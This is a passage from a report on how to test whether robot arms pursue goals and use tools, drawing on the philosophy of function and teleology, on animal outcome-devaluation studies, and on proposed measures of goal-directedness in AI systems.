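Several philosophers of biology, including Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, developed that suggestion. In Nagel's version, as Tugby presents it, a system is *plastic* if it can reach its goal by different routes or from different starting positions, and *persistent* if it compensates for changes along the way that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Moving the block before a trial tests the arm's plasticity, and nudging the rod during a trial tests its persistence.

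Nagel calls a change in the state of one part of a system a *primary variation* if it would take the system out of its goal state, or off the course towards it, should the other parts stay as they were. The system is directed at the goal if the other parts then change to compensate. For example, the rod may slip two centimetres in the gripper, so that its end would now pass in front of the block. The planning arm reaches a little further and the end still lands behind the block, whereas the replaying arm's joints move as they would have without the slip. Nagel held that being directed at a goal comes in degrees, because a system may be able to compensate for many variations or for only a few.

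Few people would say that a marble in a bowl has the goal of being at the bottom, yet it seems to meet both conditions. It rolls to the bottom from any point below the rim, and it rolls back if someone pushes it aside.

One could accept that the marble has this goal, to a very small degree. It recovers only from disturbances inside the bowl, and if someone puts it on the bench it will never get back in. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have taken this view of a magnetic compass. The position is consistent, but if even a marble has a goal, we learn very little about the arm by finding that it has one too.

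Nagel instead added the condition, which goes back to Sommerhoff, that the states of the relevant parts must be independent of one another. His example is a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that the engine spins. The faster the engine runs, the wider the arms spread and the less steam they let into the cylinders, so the speed stays roughly constant. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread. The marble has no equivalent connection that someone could remove, because the laws of motion fix both its displacement and the force that pushes it back.

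A tester can also break a connection and see whether the adjustment stops. If the planning arm's camera is unplugged, the arm should miss a block that someone has moved. If it still reached the block every time, something other than the camera would have to be guiding it there, perhaps a groove in the bench that channels every rod to the same spot.

Other theorists require a negative feedback mechanism, with something like a sensor and a loop from output back to input. This requirement also excludes the marble, and Tugby regards it as one way of meeting Nagel's condition. Checking either requirement involves looking inside the system, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had hoped to avoid, but this is usually easy with a robot. A thermostat meets both requirements, so the threshold remains low and blurry, as it was with the intentional stance.

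### Goals that nobody reaches

Some goal-directed behaviour fails in all circumstances, as when scientists search for years for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Taylor pointed out in 1950 that such cases are a problem for accounts based on behaviour, since something that doesn't exist has no alternative routes to it and sends out no signals to steer by.

If a technician took the block away while the planning arm's stored description still called for it to be within reach, the arm might use its search routine to lift a cloth, look behind a box and poke the rod under a shelf. It would seem to be searching for the block, but an arm tidying the bench could make the same movements. Tugby has a similar problem with his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while his parents slept. Since nobody came, we can't tell from what followed whether he was crying for milk, play or a cuddle.

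A natural test is to ask what would have happened if circumstances had been different. If the block had been under the shelf, an arm searching for the block would have pulled it out and stopped, while an arm that was tidying would have carried on. Israel Scheffler gives the example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. We say it is trying to get out because it would leave if the door opened.

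Tugby takes an objection to this from the philosopher Lowell Nissen. If it is freezing outside, the dog may feel the cold on its nose when the door opens and decide to stay. In that case it was trying to get out, but it isn't true that it would leave if the door opened. We could add the proviso that its goal doesn't change, or that conditions are ideal, but we would need to know its goal before we could apply either one. Tugby adds that something has to make it true that the dog would leave, and the obvious candidate is the dog's goal.

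These are good objections to Nagel's attempt to define goals in terms that don't mention goals, but they weaken a test less. Tugby denies that having a goal consists in patterns of behaviour or in facts about what a system would do, but he allows that both may well be evidence of a goal. A tester can vary the cold like any other circumstance, by opening the door on a mild day. A robot arm is easier to test than a dog, because an engineer can restore its program to the state it was in when the search began and run the search again with the block under the shelf. If the thing sought cannot exist, a tester can still plant false signs of it. Scientists hunting for an impossible element, for example, would presumably interrupt their other work to check a promising line in a spectrum.

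Some defenders of the feedback account answer that a system's goal depends on an inner representation, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. The planning arm's stored description of the result is a better candidate for a representation, and an engineer can test whether it guides the arm's search. If it does, changing the description to specify the sponge instead of the block should make the search end at the sponge.

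### Making the result worthless

All these trials change how the system can get the result. Psychologists who study animal learning also change what the result is worth, a procedure they call *outcome devaluation*. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, in which animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever, for a reward. Adams then made the reward repellent by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the animals returned to the task, those that had not been trained extensively after learning it did it less.

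The animals pressed less before they had any chance to learn that pressing now brought something nasty, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings the reward and that the reward is now bad. An animal that had learned only a link between seeing the lever and pressing it would have kept pressing. Psychologists call this persistence a habit and contrast it with goal-directed control. They withhold the reward during the test because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, its presence would allow new learning, which might itself make the animals stop.

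Researchers can also devalue a food by letting animals fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. They had 45 minutes' access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing. General fullness can't explain the difference, because they consumed similar amounts on both days.

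In this literature, "goal-directed" has a narrower meaning than it has had so far in this report. A rat that presses a lever from habit may still adjust its paw to the lever's position, so its pressing can be plastic and persistent. Behaviour that fails the devaluation test may therefore still involve guidance, even though the current value of the outcome doesn't control it. An old routine also may not be a habit. *Expected Value of Control* notes many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to the value of their outcome even after extensive training, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments that failed to produce habits in people through repetition.

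The test requires a robot arm for which results can gain and lose value. For example, an arm might learn by earning points for blocks it puts in a tray, raking in red blocks with the long rod and pulling in blue ones with a hook. Once it does both reliably, the tester makes the red blocks worthless away from the bench, by handing them to the arm and giving no points when it puts them in the tray. If the arm accepts instructions, the tester can instead tell it that red blocks no longer earn points. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* used instructions with people, who had learned to get two different outcomes by tilting a vending machine left or right and were then told that one outcome was now worth fewer credits. The instruction to the arm must be about the red blocks and not mention the rod or raking, because "stop raking" would be an order about the movement.

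The arm then goes back to the bench. The tester freezes its learning, stops awarding points, and counts how often the arm rakes for red blocks and how often it hooks blue ones.

- If it rakes less but hooks as often as before, its choice of action depends on what the result is now worth.
- If it does less of both, it may just be shutting down because no points are coming in.
- If it does as much of both as before, it may be acting from habit, or the devaluation may have failed.

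Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that incomplete devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The tester can check afterwards whether the devaluation worked by putting red and blue blocks within easy reach of the arm. If the arm still puts as many red blocks in the tray as before, the tester has little reason to trust the result.

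When the result of raking loses its value, an arm that has learned separately what each action leads to and how valuable each result is can stop raking at once. One that has learned only which actions tend to be rewarded, like Dung's creature of habit, has no reason to rake less until it has raked and received no reward.

The planning arm as described so far earns no points and has one fixed goal, getting the block within reach. That goal keeps its value for the arm even if the laboratory loses all interest in the block, so *contingency degradation* suits the arm better than devaluation. In this test, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes alongside devaluation, experimenters give an animal the same reward whether or not it acts, and the animal then acts less. The tester can install a conveyor that brings the block within reach without the arm's help.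 If the planning arm's program can predict what the conveyor will do, the arm should leave the rod alone, while the replaying arm will go on raking.

The table arm will also go on raking, because its lookup table of movements has no entries for conveyors. So its behaviour can differ visibly from the planning arm's after all. The table arm's builder could add the missing entries, but only for the variations she thought of.

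### Scoring the choices

Few robot arms pass or fail every trial, so a tester may also want to measure how goal-directed an arm's behaviour is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure is how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal.

In the rod case, the choice is among four objects, and the result counts as 1 if the block comes within reach and 0 if it doesn't. The calculation uses a family of imaginary arms, one for each possible success rate. Each of them chooses as randomly as its success rate allows, so that nothing goes into the prediction except the goal and the arm's competence. An imaginary arm that succeeds 70% of the time therefore takes the working object with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1.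 The score comes from whichever imaginary arm best predicts the real one:

$$\text{score} = \max_{\text{imaginary arms}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(\text{choice} \mid \text{scene}) - \ln \tfrac{1}{4}\right]$$

Here *P* is the probability that the imaginary arm gives to the choice the real arm makes, and the average runs over the real arm's choices. The final term subtracts the performance of someone who guesses at random among the four objects. If exactly one object works in each scene and the real arm succeeds in a proportion *q* of trials, the best predictor also succeeds in a proportion *q*, and the formula becomes

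$$\text{score} = q\ln q + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{3} + \ln 4$$

For an arm that picks the long rod 90% of the time, the terms are about −0.09, −0.34 and 1.39, which add up to 0.95 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The total is the same whether the other 10% of choices all go to the rope or are spread over the three useless objects.

The table compares several arms. In the second scene, the block is closer, but a partition leaves no room to swing the long rod, so only the short rod works. Where there are two scenes, they occur equally often.

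| What the arm does | Scenes | Success rate | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | One or two | 25% | 0 |
| Picks the long rod 90% of the time | First only | 90% | 0.95 |
| Always takes the long rod | First only | 100% | 1.39 |
| Always takes the long rod | Both | 50% | 0.14 |
| Always takes the object that works | Both | 100% | 1.39 |
| Never takes the object that works | First only | 0% | 0.29 |

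With one choice among four objects, an arm can score at most ln 4, or about 1.39. A script that always takes the long rod reaches this maximum in the first scene and beats the arm that chooses correctly 90% of the time. The script's score drops to 0.14 when the second scene is added, and stays above 0 only because the long rod is right half the time, compared with a quarter for random choice. With four equally frequent scenes that each needed a different object, the script would score exactly 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the range of situations in which one observes the system. A high score from a single fixed scene is therefore almost no evidence of a goal. The number of trials also matters, because the formula gives 1.39 for a single successful trial.

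Surprisingly, the arm in the last row, which always fails, scores higher than one that chooses at random. This is because consistent failure is also unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance, which would change the 0.29 to −0.29.

An easy task lowers the score. If the block lay close enough for the short rod to work as well, an arm that always succeeded would score only ln 2, or about 0.69, for bringing the block in. MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated four-by-ten grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without going over a cliff. As they enlarged the goal from one square towards its largest size, the score of the best possible behaviour fell, because success became weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. They also ran a version of the measure that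 searches for the goal that best fits the behaviour. That score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour closely fitted the goal of reaching those squares in particular.

The score also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. Suppose the arm's goal is to have blocks in a tray, and its choice of object affects the tray only through where the block ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the arm must then score at least as high for directedness at the block's position as for directedness at the tray. Devaluation can help, since a tester can make a full tray worthless and see whether the arm still fetches blocks.

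### Missing cheese and finer goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Many of their examples adapt one from MacDermott and colleagues, in which a mouse can go left or right and finds cheese on one side. In one variation there is no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so the measure scores a mouse that is looking for cheese no higher than one that is wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

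Rajcic and Søgaard therefore call the definition too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This is not quite right about the score, since MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a result it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard know the proof, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are correct about this, and the missing-goal problem is the same. An arm that searches for an absent block scores 0 for finding it, and so does an arm that does nothing. To tell the two arms apart, the tester has to put the block back in some of the trials.

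The measure also doesn't separate having a goal from being able to reach it. An arm with a dirty camera lens may score little more than chance even though its program uses all of the arm's capability to get the block. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system is capable of and then measures how much of that capability it uses.

Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger? Would it still want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? The planning arm's goal could be to have this block within reach, any block of that size within reach, or this block within reach inside a minute. All three fit every trial described so far. The choice of goal can also make a large difference to the score. Over the two scenes, the script that always takes the long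 rod scores 0.14 for bringing the block in but 1.39 for having the long rod in its gripper. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system without randomness can get the maximum score if we let its own actions count as its goal.

Further trials can settle some of these questions. If the tester swaps the block for a duplicate and the arm fetches that too, its goal wasn't the original block in particular, provided it could tell the two apart. But there will always be more specific descriptions of the goal that her trials haven't distinguished, and she has no grounds for choosing between them. She should report the goal only as precisely as her trials allow. In the rod case, "a block like this one within reach" is precise enough.

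It may be hard to identify a system's exact goal by examining its internal state. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that systems can pursue the same goal with very different internal states, though they allow that the classifier may have been at fault. The result is a reason for caution with learned controllers, but it matters less for the planning arm, where an engineer can find the stored description, change it and watch what happens.

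Testing for a goal is also harder when something else on the bench is making choices. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other does, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that calculating the best move soon becomes unmanageable. This problem doesn't arise in the rod case unless the technician starts moving the block in response to the arm.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. They still recommend testing systems by watching them in realistic simulations under varying constraints and looking for features such as persistence. This is close to the procedure for the rod.

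### Whether the choices make the verdict arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a more general claim. They take agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they argue that we can say whether a system has it only relative to a *frame*, which consists of four choices:

- *The boundary.* Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person, depending on the activity. The same is true of the rod once the arm has gripped it.
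- *The source of the action.* Whether a system originates its own action depends on which causal variables we include in our description. A description that leaves out the recording could make the replaying arm look like the origin of its own route.
- *What counts as a meaningful goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
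- *What counts as adaptation.* The planning arm adapts in the sense that its movements change with the position of the block. It doesn't adapt if we require its program to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. They prefer to classify systems by how information is processed. Some systems only react, some have a memory but follow fixed rules, and some have rules that change as a result of the system's own activity. In their view, only this last group can have agency.

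But their classification also seems to depend on choices. They list on/off thermostats among the systems that only react and "bang-bang" thermostats among those with a memory, although "bang-bang" is engineers' name for on/off control. Perhaps they were thinking of thermostats that take account of whether the heating is already on. Even then, someone has to decide whether the state of the switch counts as memory.

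Whether a robot counts as persistent depends on which goal the tester chooses, but the verdict is not arbitrary. The replaying arm is persistent relative to the goal of following the recording, but not relative to the goal of bringing the block in. Both are facts about the arm, just as a passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track.

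The comparison with speed has a limit. Physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. A tester could therefore wait for the results and then choose the frame that gives the verdict she wants.

However, her question rules out most frames. If she wants to know whether the arm took the rod in order to get the block, she already has a candidate goal, and she needs a boundary that includes whatever selects the movement and excludes the block. Abel and colleagues suggest usefulness for prediction as a possible principle, and this rules out more frames. For example, saying that a rock has the goal of convincing us that it is a rock adds nothing to what we can already predict about it.

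The tester still has to make some choices, such as how far to move the block and how many successes to require. The tester should write these down before the trials, report them with the verdict, and check whether reasonable alternatives would change it. Changing what counts as part of the system makes no difference in two of the cases, since the rod that rolls off the shelf fails with or without the shelf, and the planning arm passes with or without the rod. For the replaying arm, including the helpful technician does change the verdict, so the report has to name the arm and the technician together as the system that adjusted.

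## Telling a role in an action from a mere causal contribution

Suppose the block can roll, and the planning arm rakes it in a little too fast. The block rolls past the gripper towards the edge of the bench, hits a clamp that a technician screwed there to hold a lamp, and stops. Without the clamp, the block would have ended up on the floor, so the clamp helped to produce the result the arm was pursuing. But the arm didn't use the clamp. Its program has no record of the clamp, and the arm would have pulled the same way on a bare bench.

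We can give the clamp a role in the action without changing it. Suppose instead that the camera detects the clamp, and the planner finds that the arm can save time by pulling hard and letting the clamp stop the block. If the technician then removes the clamp, the arm pulls gently, or first lays the short rod across the block's path as a barrier. The clamp does the same thing to the block as before, but what the arm does now depends on what the clamp will do.

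Philosophers have mostly discussed the related question of how a thing's function differs from its other useful effects. Their stock example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise can save someone's life if a doctor hears something wrong with it, but few people would say that the heart is for making noise. Most theories of function were made for parts like hearts, which last a lifetime and recur in every generation. The arm holds a rod for ten seconds and drops it, so these theories may not work for the rod.

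### Being there because of what it does

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits a very short definition by Larry Wright with redirecting the whole debate. Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is to do Z if two things are true:

- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a result of X's being there.

*Function and Teleology* (Garson) gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on a car because they clear water. A useful effect that doesn't explain why a thing is there is only a lucky benefit. The clamp is on the bench because it holds a lamp, so it is only luck that it stops the block. The rod is in the gripper because it will reach the block without bending. If "there" can mean "in the gripper", Wright's definition gives the right answer for both objects, even though the rod is there only briefly.

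The definition also covers things nobody uses. Christopher Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that springs a leak and gives off a noxious chemical, which knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, but that isn't its function. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream props up a larger one. The current would carry off the small rock if it weren't holding up the large one, so the small rock is also there because of what it does.

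The usual fix is to require a history of selection. On Ruth Millikan's account, roughly, a thing has a function only if it belongs to a line of copies, and its function is whatever earlier copies did that explains, through selection, why the present ones exist. The leak has no function because it doesn't belong to such a line. But the rod isn't copied from earlier rods that raked in blocks either. If it came off a production line for curtain rods, we can use Millikan's account to identify its function as holding up curtains, but not to identify its role while the arm rakes with it.

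A looser kind of selection fits the arm better. Garson reports a suggestion by William Wimsatt and others that a designer who imagines several versions of a thing and makes only the best one is selecting by mental trial and error. The planning arm does something similar when it predicts what each of the four objects would do and takes the one that would work, whereas nothing picked the leak from a range of possible leaks. But comparison can't be essential to acting with a purpose. Wimsatt considered an all-knowing being that acted with a purpose without ever having to weigh alternatives, and an arm that found only the long rod on its bench could still use it.

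On Karen Neander's account, an artefact doesn't need a history to have a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she holds that a woman who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function at once, provided she believes it can deliver a hard blow and intends to use it that way. This account suits an object that someone picks up once and drops. But it relies on beliefs and intentions, which we can't assume the arm has, so we would have to replace them with the arm's stored estimates and goal.

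### Contributing to what a system can do

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that we ascribe functions to explain how a system does something, not why its parts are there. In his formal definition, which *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* quotes, a part's function is always relative to an analysis of some capacity of the whole system. The part has the function of doing something if it can do it and that ability helps the analysis explain the capacity. For example, the heart's function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how blood circulates.

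This definition doesn't depend on an object's history, so it applies easily to a rod the arm holds for ten seconds. The system is the arm together with the rod, its capacity is fetching distant blocks, and the rod's part is to pass the pull on to the block. But we can also analyse how the whole bench keeps blocks from getting lost, and then we have to include the clamp.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes a standard counterexample, a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and acts as a one-way valve. Cummins replied to such cases that no objective line separates real functions from other effects. Someone studying circulation will call the heart a pump, while someone studying body sounds can call it a noise-maker. He added that an analysis is only worth giving if the parts do something simpler than the whole and different in kind.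 The dirt fails this condition because blocking liquid is hardly simpler than controlling its flow. The clamp probably meets it, since stopping a rolling block is much simpler than fetching one.

Cummins's approach is therefore a good way to list everything that helped, but we can't use it to tell which of those things the arm used. Godfrey-Smith thinks Wright and Cummins were both right, but about different kinds of function. Wright's kind explains why a part is there and Cummins's explains how a system works, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to expect a single concept to cover both.

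Philip Kitcher tried to unite them through the idea of design. In one of his examples, a screw falls into a machine and happens to connect two parts. The designer never realised the machine needed this connection, but without it the machine wouldn't run. Kitcher says the screw's function is to connect the parts, because doing so meets a need of a designed system. Godfrey-Smith objects that this blurs the difference between a selected effect and a stroke of luck.

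The clamp is in much the same position as the screw, and Godfrey-Smith's distinction applies here. Anyone explaining how the machine runs must mention the screw, but nobody was using it when it fell in. If a mechanic later opens the machine, sees what the screw is doing and leaves it there for that reason, she has begun to use it, even though it hasn't moved.

### Contributing to a goal

Boorse's own theory is that a part's function is its contribution to a goal of the system that contains it. He roughly defines a goal as a result that the system reaches plastically and persistently, and he takes an organism's main goals to be survival and reproduction. The theory looks promising for the arm, since the trials with a moved block and a nudged rod established its goal, but the rod and the clamp both contribute to that goal.

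Boorse accepts some vagueness here. According to Mossio, Saborido and Moreno's *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), he thinks the line between having a function and merely performing one depends on how often or how consistently the part performs it. Gualtiero Piccinini, working with Justin Garson and Corey Maley, accordingly defined functions as *regular* contributions to an organism's goals. In the blog post *Teleological Functions*, Piccinini describes a fault in that definition that he learned about from Elselijn Kingma. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is exercising hard or because a poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little to the owner's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning.

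Piccinini's solution is to account for trade-offs. During exercise the body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles because it can't fully supply both, and a part left idle for such a reason isn't malfunctioning. Similarly, if the arm has only one gripper and drops the rod to catch a falling flask, the tester shouldn't conclude that the rod had no role a moment earlier.

The trade-off repair deals with parts that fail to contribute, but not with things that contribute by luck. Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, argues that Garson and Piccinini's version can't exclude the lucky ones. Their definition requires only that, when a part contributes to survival or reproduction, there is a non-negligible probability that it does so in the way in question. Hearts sometimes help people survive because a doctor hears that they sound wrong, and the chance of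 this is large enough that doctors routinely listen to them. On this definition, helping with diagnosis would be one of the heart's functions.

Rubner proposes that a part's function is the typical way in which parts of its type contribute to a goal in given circumstances, where "typical" means that nearly all of them do it. Aiding diagnosis isn't a typical contribution of hearts, even in a doctor's surgery, because only the diseased ones contribute by sounding wrong. The definition also deals with the objection that most sperm never fertilise anything, because nearly all the sperm that do contribute to producing offspring do so by fertilising an egg.

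He also says what it takes to contribute to a goal, which most earlier theories left vague. The first condition is that the system is more likely to reach its goal if the part works at a suitable rate than at an unsuitable one. A resting heart, for example, should beat at roughly 65 to 74 beats a minute. But a heart that pumps properly also thumps properly, so the thumping meets this condition too. The second condition is that intervening on the activity itself would change the chance of reaching the goal. Only pumping meets this one, because blood would stop circulating if a heart thumped without pumping, but nothing would go wrong if it pumped silently. Surgeons can't make either change, but we know enough physiology to say what would follow.

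This account of contribution is very useful, and it is easier to apply to a rod than to a heart because a tester can actually make the changes. Typicality is less useful at the bench. Rubner's theory is about organisms, and if we extend it to the bench, only one clamp may ever have contributed to this arm's goal. Stopping blocks is then trivially typical of its class, because that clamp is the only member. Rubner accepts a similar result for a mutation that lets a single bacterium digest a new sugar. The new enzyme has that function straight away, though he allows that biologists may later have to withdraw the claim. But when the arm uses an object only once, we need to know on that occasion whether the object's contribution was luck.

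An effect can also be helpful every time and still be a matter of luck. Godfrey-Smith describes flies that grow faster in the heat and therefore end up smaller as adults. Larger flies lose moisture less easily, so large size helps in dry places. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid and the cool ones dry, so the flies are larger where size helps. But the link between heat and size is an inevitable result of their metabolism, and in Puerto Rico, where the dry places are the warm ones, it works against them. Likewise, a clamp could stop a block every day for a year even though the arm's program took no account of the clamp.

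### Keeping the system going

Mossio and colleagues look for functions in the way a living system maintains itself. On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

- It helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
- That organisation in turn produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces different structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart keeps the body alive, and the body builds and feeds the heart. This gives a version of Wright's idea that a thing is there because of what it does, without appealing to evolution. The third condition excludes a candle flame, which keeps itself going by drawing in air and vaporising wax but has no distinct parts that do different things.

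The second condition separates things that have a function from things that are merely useful. Oxygen and food keep an animal alive, but the animal doesn't produce oxygen or the food it finds, so they are useful to it but have no function in it. How often something helps doesn't affect which group it belongs to.

A stick that a bird finds on the ground would at best be useful in this sense, as would a ledge that happened to stop the bird's food from rolling away. The account therefore doesn't distinguish the thing the bird uses from the thing that merely helps it. Nor does the rod or the clamp have a function in the robot arm, because the arm doesn't maintain itself. Mossio and colleagues deliberately left artefacts for later work, so it would be unfair to count this as a failure of their theory, but we can't use the theory to decide what the arm was doing with the rod.

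### The order of means and ends

Theories of action start with what someone is doing and ask what part an object plays in it. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, which operates a pump that fills a house's water tank. Somebody has poisoned the water, so he is also poisoning the people inside. If he knows about the poison and wants them dead, each description after the first answers the question "Why?" about the one before. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the tank, and fills the tank to poison them. His arm also casts a shadow on the rockery, but this isn't part of the series, because he does nothing in order to cast it and has no further purpose in casting it.

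An object has a role in an action if we have to mention it to describe what the arm does for the sake of its goal. The rod has a role when the arm grips it in order to rake. If the clamp stops the block by luck, the clamp has no role, because we can describe everything the arm does for the sake of the block without mentioning the clamp. If the arm pulls hard in order to send the block against the clamp, the description has to include the clamp, so the clamp does have a role.

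Michael Thompson developed this idea in *Life and Action* (2008). He points out that we often explain one action by a larger one still in progress, as when we say that a woman is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. She can be making an omelette even if the phone rings and she never finishes it. Similarly, the rod has a role as soon as the arm is raking with it, whether or not the block arrives.

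An object can have a role without making any useful contribution. Suppose a camera error leads the arm to treat the rope as a stiff rod. The arm picks up the rope, swings it behind the block and pulls, and the rope folds up. The arm is using the rope as a rake, but the rope does not help move the block. The clamp, by contrast, contributes but has no role.

It is hard to find out whether the order is really there. Anscombe's man can tell us why he is pumping, though he may lie. An onlooker could write down the same series for the replaying arm as for the planning arm. To show that an arm grips in order to rake, we have to change what raking requires and see whether the gripping changes too.

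Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's theory of artefacts also begins with action. As the *Artifact* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a designer draws up a *use plan* for getting some result with a thing and passes the plan to users. The thing's function is the capacity that the plan relies on. There must also be some justification for thinking that the plan will work, and this depends on what the thing can physically do.

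The planning arm has something very like a use plan. It has worked out a series of movements with the rod, and its estimates of the rod's length and stiffness support the expectation that they will succeed. Houkes and Vermaas allow the capacity to be supposed instead of actual, so this part of their account fits the rope case. The requirement that a designer communicate the plan is a problem, because nobody designed a curtain rod for raking in blocks. But people often use things in ways their designers never planned. Beth Preston gives the examples of plates used to catch water under potted plants or, in a stack, to press moisture out of tofu. An object's role depends on the user's plan, whatever the designer intended.

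### Three questions for the tester

A theory that looks only for contributions lets in the clamp, and one that looks only at plans is hard to apply to a machine that can't tell us its plan. We can combine them in a test with three questions:

1. Did the object make a difference to the result?
2. Did the agent use it because of that difference?
3. Would the agent replace it, or change what it was doing, if the object stopped making the difference?

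For the first question, the tester removes the object or changes one of its properties, and leaves everything else unchanged. If she unscrews the clamp and the block falls off the bench, the clamp made a difference. She needs to watch for backups. If a wall stands just behind the clamp, the block will stay on the bench either way, even though the clamp stopped it the first time. She can take away the wall as well, or measure exactly where the block comes to rest.

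The first question needs a small change when an attempt fails. The rope made no useful difference, but it would have made one if it had been as stiff as the arm's program recorded. The other two questions are then about the difference it would have made.

To answer the second question, the tester changes the object before the arm starts and sees whether the arm's choice or movements change. If the arm is using the clamp, it pulls hard only when the clamp is in place, but if the clamp helps only by luck, the arm pulls equally hard without it. The tester can also swap a stiff rod for a floppy one of the same length and see whether the arm still takes it.

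The arm's movements can depend on an object that it isn't using. For example, it swings round a flask on the bench because the flask is an obstacle. The smooth bench top is a harder case. The planning arm may pull less firmly on a smooth surface than on a rough one, which only shows that it allows for the surface. If it took a detour to drag the block across the smooth half of the bench because the block slides better there, it would be using the smoothness. The tester should therefore ask whether the arm does something so that the object will make its task easier.

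The third question is whether the rod's stiffness still controls what the arm does once it has begun to pull. The tester could build a rod with a hidden joint and unlock the joint remotely during the pull. An arm using the rod for its stiffness should put the limp rod down and look for another, or perhaps hold it beyond the joint. If the arm keeps sweeping, it may have chosen the rod for its stiffness earlier, but the stiffness no longer controls what it does.

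A negative answer is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the arm may have no sensor that can detect that the rod has gone limp, or no other object to use. If the arm moves with its camera off, the tester should unlock the joint in view of the camera between two attempts and check which object the arm takes next.

### Crossing colour with stiffness

The second question is the hardest to answer, because useful properties usually occur alongside others. For example, a robot arm might learn by reward to rake in a block, in training where every stiff rod is red and every floppy rod is blue. If the arm then takes a red rod every time and gets the block, we can't tell from its choices whether it selects rods for their stiffness or their color, because it would choose the same rods either way.

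To separate color from stiffness, the tester reverses their pairing, a method that also works for animals. In each of 20 trials, she lays out a red floppy rod and a blue stiff rod of the same length, swapping their positions at random. She freezes the arm's learning, as in the devaluation test. The arm takes the red rod 17 times.

If colour and stiffness made no difference to the arm, it would take either rod with a probability of one half. The probability that it would then take red at least 17 times is

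$$P(17 \text{ or more}) = \frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1140+190+20+1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.0013$$

So luck is a poor explanation. Twelve red choices would have been weak evidence against it, since an indifferent arm takes red at least that often in about a quarter of such series. The calculation assumes independent trials. If the program is deterministic and the scene is identical each time, 20 choices give no more evidence than one, so the tester should also vary things like the lighting and the exact position of the block.

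Stiffness made the difference in training, because a blue stiff rod would have brought in the block and a red floppy one wouldn't have. But the arm chose rods by their colour. It used them as rakes, so they had a role in the action, but it didn't select them for the stiffness that made them work.

One might object that this is too strict. A camera can't detect stiffness, so any arm that chooses by looking must rely on another property, such as colour, thickness or shine. Perhaps this arm took the red rods because red was its evidence that they were stiff. People likewise pick red strawberries because the red ones are ripe, and we don't say that they care only about the colour.

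A further trial can help settle this. The tester lets the arm press each rod against the bench before choosing, so that it can feel the red one bend. If the arm has an estimate of stiffness, and red only raises that estimate, the bending should lower it and the arm should switch to blue. If it still takes the red rod, colour itself is probably steering its choice. This assumes that the arm can use what it feels. An arm that never had a force sensor in training may not have learned that a rod that bends is not stiff, in which case the trial shows only that the arm has no better way than colour to tell which rods are stiff.

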